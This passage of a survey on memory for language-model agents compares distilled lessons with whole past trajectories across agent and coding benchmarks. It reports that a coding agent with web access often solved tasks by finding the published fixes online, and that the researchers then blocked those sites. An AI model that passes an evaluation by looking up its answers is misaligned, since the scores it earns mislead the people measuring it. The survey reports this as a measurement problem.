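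A single bad lesson can cause much of the harm. One WebShop store held eight workflows, all distilled from perfect purchases. One workflow was for turning to the next page of results when nothing on the first page matched, and it had no rule for when to stop. With this workflow in the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini turned pages 421 times over 50 tasks and solved 7. Without it, the agent turned pages 181 times and solved 14. GPT-5-mini solved 23 tasks without the workflow, up from 18 with it. These are single runs, but the change in behaviour is what one would expect from the workflow's text.

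### Rules invented from failed attempts

A model can learn false lessons from its failed attempts. In a run of 200 puzzles, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its failed programs as well as its successful ones, along with the wrong output each failed program had produced. They expected the model to use the failures to remove bad lessons, but it turned patterns in the faulty code into new bad lessons.

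Two of the five lessons left at the end described the same rule, which no puzzle in the set followed. It told the solver to "normalize" "glyph-like" objects made of strokes by shifting one stroke within each object. The researchers traced the rule to a line of code that recurred in the failed programs and erased the leftmost cell of a row. The model had mistaken this bug for a deliberate operation and written detailed steps for carrying it out.

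This is only one case, and the researchers do not report how much these two lessons lowered the score. But it is relevant to every system that distils lessons from failures, including ReasoningBank and ExpeL. The same programs could have produced a sound lesson, such as "do not erase the leftmost cell". To draw that lesson, the model has to identify which part of a failed attempt was the mistake, and the wrong output alone may not reveal it.

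### Which part of an update does the damage

Repeated distillation could hurt performance in three ways. The model may lose information the first time it summarises a solution. Its earlier lessons may bias new ones because they are in the prompt during each update. Or editing old lessons may gradually destroy them. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order, updated the store after each one, and restricted what an update could do. The table shows accuracy on new puzzles from the same families after 400 updates.

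| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Add lessons and rewrite old ones | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the whole solutions, with no distillation | 76.6 |

The model scored 38.6% without memory, so it did barely better after 400 updates with free rewriting. The table only partly supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Forbidding edits alone gained 6.8 points, which is no larger than the usual variation between runs of the rewriting version. Also hiding the old lessons gained another 20 points. The influence of old lessons on new ones therefore seems to matter at least as much as editing.

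The three middle figures also appear to come from single runs, since each is a whole number of puzzles out of 50. When the model updated its lessons after every eight puzzles instead of every one, hiding the old lessons no longer helped. Letting the model delete lessons but not edit them still helped, with 66% against 56% when it could only add them. Hiding the old lessons is also impractical, because the model can't avoid duplicating them. In the runs with eight puzzles per update, the store grew to nearly five times as many entries and eventually no longer fitted in the context window.

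The 76.6% score came from examples that included the correct program. When the examples instead described each solution in words, the model scored 70.4%, almost the same as with lessons it wrote once and never revised. Summarising each solution once may therefore lose little beyond the code itself, and most of the damage comes from later updates.

### Whole records against lessons from the same work

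Zhang and colleagues then compared three distilling methods with an agent that had all the original records in its prompt. The table gives success rates in percent on 48 ALFWorld test tasks and 100 AppWorld test tasks.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | All records | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 60 | 48 | 50 |
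| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73 | 81 | 81 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 65 | 68 | 68 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5-mini | 14 | 23 | 13 | 19 | 8 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 68 | 64 |

On ALFWorld, the records clearly did best, and four repeats with the two GPT models gave the same ranking. On AppWorld, the differences were smaller and lessons sometimes did better. ACE with Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 74% of tasks, compared with 70% for the best selection of records. With Qwen3.5-27B, a version of ACE that could see the correct answers solved 76%, compared with 73% for all records. On WebShop, workflows gave GPT-5-mini an average reward of 59 out of 100, between 53 for all records and 63 for a selection of 32. Most of these gaps amount to a few tasks.

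The paper's scoring favours the records. It counts a distilling method as beaten if any of six versions of the records does better, and the best of six noisy results tends to be high.

More importantly, the "whole" records in these tests were themselves summaries. For AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B wrote a prose summary of each trajectory to keep the prompt short, and the results tables label the ALFWorld and WebShop records as summarised too. The comparison is therefore mainly between summarising each attempt once, on its own, and combining many attempts into lessons that the model keeps revising, so it shows little about whether a single summary is worse than a full trajectory. The ARC-AGI puzzles, with their complete solutions, are a better test of that.

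Other comparisons suggest that the answer depends on the task. ReasoningBank's lessons beat whole trajectories on web tasks, as described earlier. *Memory Tax* (2026) tested four distilling methods with the small model Qwen3.5-4B, against an agent that retrieved the trajectories of the most similar tasks. Distilled workflows and strategies could do better on web tasks, where trajectories are long, but several of the methods did worse on tasks that involve calling tools, where a call has to be exact and a trajectory contains the exact call.

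### Why lessons looked safer across task types

The results of Hu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues come from quite different designs.

| | Hu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | The same kind as the records, or a different kind | Mostly the same kinds as the records |
| Material in the prompt | One trajectory, or about three lessons | Usually the whole store |
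| Distillation | Once for each episode, with no later rewriting | Up to hundreds of updates to one store |

The two studies' results agree where their designs overlap. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested on kinds of task that were already in the store, which is where whole trajectories do best. On ALFWorld, Hu and colleagues' agent also did better with whole trajectories as long as its store held only the kind of task being tested.

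The amount of material in the prompt matters too, because a record of the wrong kind can do more harm when the model has no better one to follow. When Zhang and colleagues cut the ALFWorld records to a fixed selection of 16, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 92% to 73%, below the 79% it scored without memory, and the two GPT models lost 13 and 14 points. But these selections did not depend on the task, so they are only a rough guide to how retrieval would perform.

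The number of distillations explains why lessons helped in one study and decayed in the other. Hu and colleagues' agent distilled lessons once from placing an object, and they raised its success at cleaning an object before placing it. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly the same pair of ALFWorld tasks, but GPT-5-nano kept distilling lessons about placing, and they interfered more and more with cleaning. The models differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it agrees with the experiment that restricted each update. The evidence therefore supports repeated distillation as the main cause of the decline, and a match between the records and the task as the main reason that whole trajectories do well. Neither study varied the kind of task, the amount retrieved and the number of distillations together, which would show how much each contributes.

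A distilled lesson can still be unsafe if it prescribes a procedure. *MetaDecomp* (2026) stored procedures distilled from trajectories and tested them across ALFWorld task types with the small model Qwen3-4B. Procedures from cleaning, cooling and heating improved simple placing, but procedures from placing lowered success at cleaning and cooling below the level with an empty memory. The placing procedures left out the cleaning or cooling step, as a placing trajectory would. Many of Hu and colleagues' lessons were general advice, such as to check countertops first, which can't omit a step because it doesn't list any.

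A different weakness of general advice is that agents may ignore it. In the tampering experiments by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, agents relied on trajectories far more than on the lessons beside them. Even when the researchers removed the trajectories, changing what the lessons said had only a mild effect. Lessons may seem safe partly because a model that hardly uses them loses little when they are wrong.

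Notes also did less harm than full records when the environment changed, though they still did harm. *Experience Rot* gave agents tasks that they could rarely complete without experience of an earlier task, and changed the service between the two. The change hurt agents less when they had their own notes from the earlier task than when they had the whole conversation. One likely reason is that agents with notes searched the current documentation in 24 to 34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents with the conversation. But 60 to 73% of the note files recorded the outdated field or value, and this rose to 92% when the agent had also saved a script.

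A stored value may still be unsafe to reuse after it has been corrected. One puzzle-playing agent in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* corrected the direction of a control that had reversed between levels, then reused the corrected direction in the next level, where the control had reversed again.

### Keeping the records behind the lessons

Zhang and colleagues propose that designers keep the original records and test any distilled memory against them. They don't recommend abandoning lessons altogether, since whole records grow without limit and combining what several of them have in common requires some abstraction.

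On ARC-AGI Stream, the researchers let the model choose whether to keep a whole solution, delete an entry or distil several into a lesson. It quickly filled the space for whole solutions and distilled little. With only its lessons in the prompt, it did no better than without memory, while with only the whole solutions it kept nearly all the gain from memory. A version that could not distil at all did just as well. The benefit of choosing was inconsistent, though. In ten repeated runs, choosing beat compulsory distillation by 49.0% to 43.2% when the model updated after every puzzle, but not when it updated after every 8 or 32.

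Waiting longer between updates also helped. With compulsory distillation after every 32 puzzles, accuracy was 59.0%, compared with 43.2% after every puzzle. The larger batches gave the model more examples of each family to compare, and the lessons went through fewer revisions. But 59.0% is still well below the 76.6% for whole solutions.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* reports that ACE was designed to make small, incremental updates to avoid "context collapse", where a model that rewrites its whole memory shrinks it into something much less informative. The seven-system comparison suggests that small updates alone do not prevent a decline. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* adds that weaker models need less memory in their prompts than stronger ones, which the work on ACE did not examine.

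Repeated distillation can also go well. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows an ALFWorld store in which advice about using a desk lamp gained support from new kinds of object, while incidental details, such as where a remote control ended up, faded. The agent also failed to find an apple and a potato in early episodes. After it succeeded with the same kinds of object in later episodes, the stored explanation for the failures changed to the amount of searching required. The system's own designers selected this case, but it shows an update correcting an earlier interpretation in response to new evidence.

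A system can make such corrections possible by linking each lesson to the episodes behind it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes WikiTrace, in which the agent starts from the lessons and follows links to the evidence under certain conditions. If a lesson no longer states when it applies, the agent can then find that information in the linked trajectory. WikiTrace's evaluation counts the tasks that memory newly solves separately from those it newly breaks. In an average, a store that fixes ten tasks and breaks eight would look almost the same as one that fixes two and breaks none.

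## Do records of earlier work help a coding agent?

Software repair is a good place to test an agent's memory because a project's tests show whether a change works, and its history contains many earlier changes, some relevant to the new task and many not. In 2026 evaluations, giving agents records of earlier work mostly produced small gains, and it also made them fail some tasks they would otherwise have solved.

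### Building a history for each task

In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 555 tasks from two sets of real software problems, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each task comes from a pull request, which is a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before accepting. For each task, they searched the same project for earlier pull requests that the developers had mentioned or that had changed the same files. They kept only work finished before the task's own pull request was opened, and reviewers removed anything that gave away the solution.

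The search produced 4,869 earlier tasks from 22 projects, about nine for each new task. DeepSeek's V4-Pro model sorted them into three grades:

- **Strongly related** tasks offer direct help, such as the same underlying cause or code that the agent can adapt.
- **Weakly related** tasks offer useful background on that part of the project, but their solutions don't carry over.
- **Unrelated** tasks offer no real help, even if they changed the same file.

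Three engineers checked the grades and kept 88% of them. Three others labeled a large sample without seeing the grades, and 92 to 97% of their labels matched the final ones. In the SWE-bench Verified part, 40% of the earlier tasks were strongly or weakly related.

The researchers also made every earlier task executable by rebuilding the project as it stood at the time. The agent can therefore work through the earlier tasks itself, and its records are its own trajectories, including its mistakes, rather than the developers' finished changes.

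### Blocking the published fixes

The real fixes for these tasks are public. Chen and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with DeepSeek's V4-Flash model on the 344 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With unrestricted web access and no memory, the agent solved 93.3% of them, often by finding the original fix online. When the researchers blocked search engines, code-hosting sites and the project's version history, but still let the agent install the software it needed, its success rate fell to 73.2%.

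This 20-point difference is far larger than any effect of memory in the study. A test that allows web access would mostly measure how well the agent looks up answers, leaving little room for memory to help.

### Measuring Rescue and Harm

In three runs without memory, the agent failed 133 of the 344 tasks at least twice and solved the other 211 at least twice. To limit the cost, the researchers tested all the usually failed tasks but only 50 of the usually solved ones. They then ran the agent three more times without memory to get a fresh baseline. Its success rate was 35.3% on the usually failed tasks and 94.0% on the usually solved ones.

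Each task came with three versions of its history:

- **Relevant history** has only the related earlier tasks, between 3 and 10 of them.
- **Noisy history** adds unrelated tasks, for a total of 7 to 21.
- **Repo history** has the related tasks plus the most recent other work on the project, for a total of 13 to 35.

The agent worked through the history in date order while a memory system recorded what it did. The researchers then froze the recorded memory and had the agent attempt the new task three times. They compared five memory systems, which save notes, short facts or summaries, with a version that put every full trajectory in the prompt.

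Chen and colleagues count gains and losses separately, as the evaluation of WikiTrace does. Rescue measures how often the agent succeeds with memory where it failed without, and Harm measures the reverse. If *k*ᵢ of the three runs on task *i* succeed without memory and *m*ᵢ succeed with it, there are nine ways to pair a run without memory with a run with it. Over *N* tasks,

$$\text{Rescue} = \frac{1}{9N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(3-k_i)\,m_i, \qquad \text{Harm} = \frac{1}{9N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}k_i\,(3-m_i)$$

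Suppose the agent solves a task in one of three runs without memory and two of three with it. Four of the nine pairs count as Rescue (2 × 2) and one counts as Harm (1 × 1). The difference, 3/9, equals the rise in the success rate from one third to two thirds.

Chance also affects both measures. If an agent solves a task half the time, with or without memory, its Rescue and Harm rates on that task will each average 25%, even though memory has changed nothing. Harm alone therefore overstates the damage, and comparing it with Rescue is more informative.

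### What memory gained and lost

The table gives percentages. The Rescue, Harm and success figures for memory systems are averages over the five systems.

| Tasks | History | Success without memory | Success with memory systems | Rescue | Harm | Success with whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually failed | Relevant | 35.3 | 39.9 | 11.7 | 7.1 | 39.1 |
| Usually failed | Noisy | 35.3 | 38.8 | 11.5 | 8.0 | 37.3 |
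| Usually failed | Repo | 35.3 | 40.0 | 11.7 | 7.0 | 39.6 |
| Usually solved | Relevant | 94.0 | 94.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 97.3 |
| Usually solved | Noisy | 94.0 | 93.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 92.7 |
| Usually solved | Repo | 94.0 | 93.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 90.0 |

Claude-Mem did best on the 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, solving 42.6%, about ten more tasks than with no memory. It writes an observation after the agent's tool calls and a summary of the agent's progress. MemOS did worst, solving 35.3% with the repo history, the same as with no memory.

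On the usually solved tasks, Harm exceeded Rescue once the history included unrelated work, but only by half a percentage point, or about four runs out of 750. The baseline varied by about 2 points from run to run. The evidence that unrelated history does damage is also mixed. Harm rose from the relevant to the noisy history in both groups of tasks, but on the usually failed tasks it was no higher with the long repo history than with relevant work alone. Whole trajectories showed the clearest decline, from 97.3% to 90.0% on the usually solved tasks.

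If the 50 sampled tasks are typical of the 211, the average memory system would help the agent solve about eight more of the benchmark's 344 tasks with a relevant history and about four more with a noisy one, a gain of 1 to 2 percentage points. A wider test of 29 other memory systems, on 150 tasks with relevant history, had similar results. The agent solved 47.8% of tasks without memory and between 46.0% and 52.7% with it, depending on the system. A simple text search over the records reached 50.0%, higher than about half of the systems. Each system had only one run, so their ranking is unreliable.

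Memory seems to help agents make the right change more than it helps them find the right file. Chen and colleagues looked at 68 tasks that the agent failed in all three fresh runs without memory. Even in those runs, it edited 74% of the files that the developers' fix changed, and memory rarely raised this figure. Memory did raise the share of the fix's exact edits that the agent reproduced, from 11.0% to as much as 14.8%, and the share of previously failing tests that it made pass, from 18.1% to between 23% and 29%. Part of these gains is due to chance, because the researchers chose tasks that those same baseline runs had failed.

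### Four ways to misuse a record

To find out how memory causes failures, Chen and colleagues took 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory and read the trajectories in which it failed with memory. They counted a failure only if a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision, which left 115 cases. The agents tended to treat the memory as a solution without checking whether it suited the task. The cases fall into four overlapping types.

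**Incompatible assumptions** occur when the agent adopts a memory whose assumptions do not hold for the new task. One benchmark task was to add an option for keeping an array's metadata, such as its units, to the function `where` in the data-processing library xarray. The agent learned that some existing methods keep metadata by default. Applying this rule to a function that normally drops metadata would break programs that rely on that behaviour. This type of failure was most frequent with relevant history, so even closely related work can rest on different assumptions.

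The most common type of failure with every history was applying an old solution to the wrong part of the program or the wrong stage of a process. This often happened after the agent had found the right files. *VibeMemBench* (2026), another test of memory on coding tasks, has an example from the web library aiohttp. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved one task in all four runs without memory, but failed in all four after reading a 334-line record of a different problem, which led it to edit the error handling in another file.

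**Excess scope.** An agent may extend an old solution further than the new task requires. In a VibeMemBench task on the battery-modelling library PyBaMM, the record described a small adjustment to a block of backward-compatibility code. Kimi-K2.7-Code deleted the whole block, and its successes fell from two runs in four to none. With the same record, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's successes rose from none to three.

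In a **failure to revise**, the agent keeps an edit that came from memory although the evidence contradicts it. The agent in the xarray task did revise. Its first change made the existing methods lose metadata, and it corrected the change after a test failed. An agent with this fault would have kept the change and looked for the cause elsewhere. This was the rarest type of failure, and it occurred most often with the long repo history.

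### Fewer steps, more tokens

When given whole trajectories, the agent took about 34% fewer steps (model responses) and wrote 28% fewer tokens across both groups of tasks than it did without memory. The five memory systems left both figures almost unchanged. About half of the saved steps fell between the agent's first and last edits, and the agent also made fewer searches and read fewer files.

Adding earlier trajectories made the prompt much longer. On the usually failed tasks, the agent processed 6.5 million input tokens per task without memory, 16.3 million with the trajectories of a relevant history, and 32.9 million with those of a repo history. With the repo history, it took 113 steps instead of 185, but it processed about 290,000 tokens per step instead of 35,000. Taking fewer steps also did not guarantee success, since the usually solved tasks had their lowest success rate (90.0%)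 in the condition with the fewest steps.

Chen and colleagues attribute the saving to information that shorter records tend to leave out: the order in which the agent inspected the code, its failed attempts, its revisions and its test results. In the xarray task, the whole trajectory shows the agent reading the existing methods, changing code that they share, seeing a test fail, correcting the default and passing the same five tests. The memory system Mem0 might reduce this to one rule, that the methods should keep metadata when the option is unspecified, since its model is instructed to leave out transient exploration and isolated test results. The rule gives the right behaviour, but the next agent has to find the relevant code and tests again and gets no warning about the change that failed.

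That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by removing parts of the trajectories. Claude-Mem can record the failed test and the repair, yet it hardly reduced the number of steps. A whole trajectory also includes the text of the files that the earlier agent read, which may spare the next agent from finding and opening them.

### Choosing the right record

A short summary can work better than a whole trajectory if it comes from the right task. *SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 99 software tasks, each linked to one of 300 tasks that the model had already attempted. Two tasks were linked if the project's records of the earlier one mentioned the new one, directly or through another task, or if one pull request resolved both. The agent received either the whole trajectory of the related task, which averaged about 25,600 tokens, or its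 closing summary, which averaged 217. In two other versions, the agent could search all 300 records and choose among them.

| Records available | Tasks solved (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | $0.79 |
| Summary of the related task | 34.3 | $0.85 |
| All summaries, agent chooses | 22.2 | $0.91 |
| Trajectory of the related task | 27.3 | $0.77 |
| All trajectories, agent chooses | 26.3 | $0.98 |

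With the right summary, the agent solved eight more of the 99 tasks. When it had to choose a summary itself, it found the right one for only 36% of the tasks and solved four fewer than without any records. A wrong summary probably misleads the agent because it is short and sounds conclusive. With the right whole trajectory, the agent solved only one more task than without records, perhaps because the trajectories include false starts, and the researchers deliberately kept failed attempts in the pool.

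On the benchmark's full set of 376 related tasks, the right summary helped all five agents tested, by 1.1 to 5.3 points. But in at least 113 of these tasks, the same pull request resolved both the earlier problem and the new one, so a summary of the earlier attempt may describe much of the new solution. Chen and colleagues criticise the benchmark for this kind of leak, since it doesn't always require the earlier task to come first. Their own design prevents such leaks, which may partly explain their smaller gains.

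*VibeMemBench* measured the gap between a useful record and the records that memory systems deliver. Its 111 tasks come with 3,634 trajectories from the same projects. The researchers kept a task only if a short note from an earlier trajectory, giving the type of bug, its cause, the fix and a lesson, had raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate. When they gave these notes to five other models, four improved by 1.1 to 4.5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not change. None of the gains was clearly distinguishable from chance, even though every task had been selected because a note had helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

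Four memory systems then built and retrieved their own records from the same trajectories. They were tested with three of the models, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the model did no better than without memory. The systems had usually found relevant history but stored it badly. Some kept long stretches of raw conversation, while others reduced the fix to a generic sentence. Deleting random lines from the long records helped about as much as deleting misplaced instructions, so length seems to have caused much of the harm. Retrieving more records did not help either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower with any number of Mem0 records from one to five than it did without memory.

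The same record could help one model and hurt another. One record about aiohttp described a mistaken edit from an earlier attempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the edit almost word for word and went from two successes in four runs to none. Kimi-K2.7-Code used only the names of the file and function, found the real fault nearby, and went from one success to four. When a record helped one of these two models and hurt the other, it nearly always helped the one that had done worse without memory.

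The largest share of cases in which the memory systems lowered a model's score on a task, about 43%, involved tasks that the model had solved in all four runs without memory. Some of this is inevitable, because a perfect score can only fall. In a control with a few irrelevant sentences about dumplings, a cat and a library in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 22 successful runs on these tasks, compared with 26 when it had the useful notes. Chance or the presence of extra text can therefore explain much of the apparent harm.

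Other results suggest that the pattern is real. *REM* (2026) found that the same memory helped coding agents of average ability but lowered the scores of the strongest ones by several points, in a comparison with one run per agent. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction learned from one family of code repairs could hurt performance on others. An agent that kept separate memories for each family scored 0.063 higher than one with a shared memory and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory, so the shared memory was slightly worse than no learning. According to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a 2025 agent called CTIM-Rover also failed to beat its baseline after its designers added memories from other tasks, which they blamed on distracting records.

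### One piece of advice for a whole kind of task

A coding agent doesn't have to choose a record if the same short advice suits every task of a given kind. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) produced such advice from the reasoning traces of small models that can answer either directly or after long reasoning. Their method has four steps.

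1. The small model answers each practice problem in both modes. The researchers keep the problems where reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse.
2. A larger model reads both answers and the trace, and explains why the reasoning helped or hurt.
3. A larger model combines these explanations into three candidate prompts, with instructions on what to do and what to avoid.
4. The candidate that scores best on a separate set of problems becomes the advisory prompt.

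The resulting prompts added only 56 tokens on average. One prompt, for predicting whether a program will crash, told the model to follow the program on its actual input, check the types of the values, and report the first failure. The researchers tested four small models on this task, on writing code, and on predicting a program's input or output. Without long reasoning, the models did better with the added instructions in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 3.5 points on average. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain, from 44.7% to 56.2% on predicting crashes.

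The traces contributed to these gains. When the larger model saw only the answers and whether they were correct, the resulting prompts were worse in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. But the advice did not fully replace reasoning. The two Qwen models scored 16.8 points higher with their full reasoning than with the advice alone, while the two Gemma models scored 1.3 points higher.

General checks carried over to new problems. More than half of the prompts included instructions to track a program's changing state, about half to work through a concrete example, and about a third to check unusual cases. Warnings about what to avoid were less reliable. Removing them lowered scores by about 1.5 points on crash prediction and code writing but raised scores by 3.6 points on input prediction.

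Whether advice carried over to another model depended on the task. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, when a model used advice from its own traces or from those of another model.

| Task | Own advice | Another model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting crashes | +6.0 | +4.4 |
| Writing code | +3.6 | +2.7 |
| Predicting inputs | +3.5 | −0.7 |
| Predicting outputs | +0.8 | −0.7 |

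Faisal and colleagues suggest that checks with a definite answer, such as whether an operation accepts a certain type of value, are easier to share between models than a strategy that suits one model. Borrowed advice fixed 47% of the failures that only the receiving model had and 21% of those that both models shared, though the researchers had expected it to help more with shared failures. The model that supplied the advice had solved the problems that only the receiving model failed, so its advice was more likely to include what was missing.

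The study also compared these prompts with those of GEPA, a program that improves a prompt by repeatedly testing it and having a model reflect on the results. The two methods were equally accurate on average, but GEPA's prompts were about 12 times as long and sometimes included detailed solutions to earlier problems. One such prompt misled Qwen3-4B on a new problem, which was to count the texts a person might have meant to type if they held down at most one key too long. For "aaaa", the answer is 4, because the person may have meant one, two, three or four letters.

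In general, the unchanged text is one possibility, and each run of *L* identical letters adds *L* − 1 more:

$$1 + \sum_{\text{runs}} (L - 1)$$

For "abbcccc", this gives 1 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 5. GEPA's prompt contained recipes for three unrelated problems and a rule for any problem that allows "at most *K*" special actions. The rule was to use dynamic programming, which builds an answer from a table of partial results, and to record in the table how many special actions the solution has used. Qwen3-4B built the table but did not record whether the one mistake had already happened, so its program allowed several mistakes and returned 5 for "aaaa" and 10 for "abbcccc".

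The short advisory prompt told the model to derive the counting rule and try a difficult example. With this prompt, the model rejected dynamic programming, found the formula and passed all 34 tests. The model answered only once with each prompt, so the difference could be luck. GEPA's rule would also have worked if the model had followed it completely.

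## How can an earlier solution be fitted to the task at hand?

Qwen3-4B went wrong on the typing problem because its prompt contained a recipe for a broad class of problems and the model had to adapt it on its own. Designers have tried to help with this adaptation by choosing records according to how much of them will transfer, storing lessons with the conditions under which they apply, or having a model write new guidance for every task.

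### Choosing records by what will transfer

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, call the method in a trajectory transferable knowledge and the facts about its particular setting non-transferable. Both are in the prompt, so both can influence the agent's next action. Their method selects the demonstration with the lowest value of

$$J_i = I(d_i; TK_i) - \beta\, I(TK_i; A_t)$$

where *d*ᵢ is the demonstration, *TK*ᵢ its transferable knowledge and *A*ₜ the agent's next action. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is low when the extracted knowledge contains few details of its source. The second is high when that knowledge helps to predict the next action, and *β* sets its weight.

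Nobody can calculate these quantities directly, so DICE approximates them.

1. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, writes down the transferable knowledge in each demonstration. The researchers assume that this makes the first term equal for all demonstrations, so they drop it.
2. The next action is still unknown, so the same model writes down the knowledge that the agent's current situation seems to call for.
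3. The program selects the demonstrations whose extracted knowledge has the highest cosine similarity to the text from step 2.

In practice, DICE runs a similarity search over summaries of what each record teaches, whereas earlier systems searched task descriptions. This working version drops the penalty for incidental detail, and the agent still sees the selected trajectories in full. The paper proves that a lower *J* gives a tighter upper limit on the gap between performance on seen and unseen cases. But a tighter limit doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, and the working version never computes *J*.

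DICE selects examples again at every step. In one case, the agent had to name the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded Ignite! Learning, Inc., and its first search found nothing. With fixed examples, the agent tried more and more specific searches and gave up. With DICE, the agent shortened the query to "Ignite! Learning", found Neil Bush, and answered Barbara Bush.

The table shows success rates in percent for a ReAct agent running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. KATE picks the nearest examples by embedding, and EPR trains a separate model to pick them.

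| How the agent gets its examples | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 32.1 | 57.5 | 28.0 |
| KATE, once per task | 34.7 | 58.2 | 30.5 |
| EPR, once per task | 36.5 | 60.3 | 30.1 |
| DICE, once per task | 36.3 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| DICE, at every step | 41.4 | 67.9 | 35.0 |

On ALFWorld, choosing examples once by transferable knowledge solved five more of the 134 tasks than using fixed examples, and choosing again at every step solved nine more on top of that. Most of the gain therefore came from refreshing the examples, which had not helped the agents that Ferraz and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues did not refresh KATE's examples in the same way, so the extracted knowledge may matter less than it appears to from the table. DICE also improved LATS, an agent that searches through several possible courses of action, by 8.1 points on HotpotQA but only 1.5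 on WebShop.

DICE ranks records but never rejects any. If a store holds only records of placing objects, an agent that has to clean a bowl first will still receive the highest-ranked of those records.

### Storing the conditions with the lesson

A lesson can instead specify when it applies. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes DualPM, a memory with one list of lessons from successes and one from failures. Each lesson has a title, advice, evidence, a confidence rating and an applicability field, which names a phase of the work and a trigger that the agent can observe. For example, one travel-booking lesson applies during error recovery when the user provides credentials for an action, and its advice is to try those credentials before asking for others. The prompt tells the agent to use a lesson when its trigger is observable and to treat the evidence as examples, not as facts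 about the current task.

The model that writes the lessons looks for successes and failures within each attempt, so a failed task can still yield a success lesson. After every 20 tasks, it reviews the trajectories without seeing the correct answers and drafts up to two lessons of each kind per task. It then merges the drafts into the two lists, which hold up to ten lessons each. DualPM has no search step, so both lists go into every prompt and the agent has to decide from the triggers which lessons are relevant.

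In a test of 720 tasks, GPT-5.5 had to search a large collection for the right tools and then use them. It answered 68.1% correctly without memory, 71.0% with failure lessons, 72.2% with success lessons and 73.2% with both. Failure lessons raised the share of necessary tools that the agent found from 75.2% to 81.0%, while success lessons raised it to 78.7%. Success lessons cut the number of turns per task from 6.1 to 5.4. Using both kinds of lessons raised the price-weighted token cost to 2.3 times that of no memory.

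The lessons also helped on unfamiliar tasks. Agents using lessons from another user's tasks, mostly in different domains, answered 75.0% correctly, compared with 72.0% without memory and 78.0% with lessons from their own tasks. But no experiment removed the triggers, so how much they contributed is unknown. On 200 tasks from another benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 69.8% with DualPM and 68.5% with ReasoningBank, whose items have no separate trigger field.

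Stating when a strategy applies may not be enough. *When Not to Imitate* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BASM, a system that adds four fields to each stored skill: when the skill applies, warning signs, actions to avoid, and how to recover from a failed step. The procedure comes from successful attempts, and the warnings and recovery notes come from failed attempts, where available. In the shop example above, a failed cancellation could supply the warning sign "already shipped" and the recovery note "request a return". A checker compares each proposed tool call with these fields and can block or revise it before it runs.

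Lin and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on cases where a retrieved skill resembled the task but the task needed a different tool. They measured the model's score for the most likely wrong tool minus its score for the best alternative, which was either the right tool or no tool. The difference was 7.31 without skills, 10.71 with two skills drawn only from successes, and 2.26 with BASM. Skills from successes therefore made the wrong choice more likely, an effect the researchers call the Skill Imitation Trap. BASM's added fields reduced the preference for the wrong tool, but because the scores are logarithmic, a difference of 2.26 still makes that tool about ten times as likely as the alternative.

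The table gives success rates in percent on 168 AppWorld tasks for four Qwen models, which range from 8 to 397 billion parameters.

| Model | No memory | Skills from successes | Plus when they apply | BASM (all four fields) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 66.1 | 60.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.1 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 54.8 |

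A field stating when a skill applies, used alone, helped one model, made no difference to two, and left Qwen3-32B below its result without memory. Using all four fields together worked best in every case. The paper's headline gain of 23.8 points is measured against using no memory. Compared with ordinary skills, the largest gain was 10.7 points, and the largest model gained 1.8 points, or three tasks. The researchers switched off the models' long reasoning, which might have caught some unsuitable skills without any added fields.

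BASM's recovery step mattered as much as its text. Without it, Qwen3-8B solved 29.2% of the AppWorld tasks, slightly fewer than with no memory.

### Checking a lesson against the present situation

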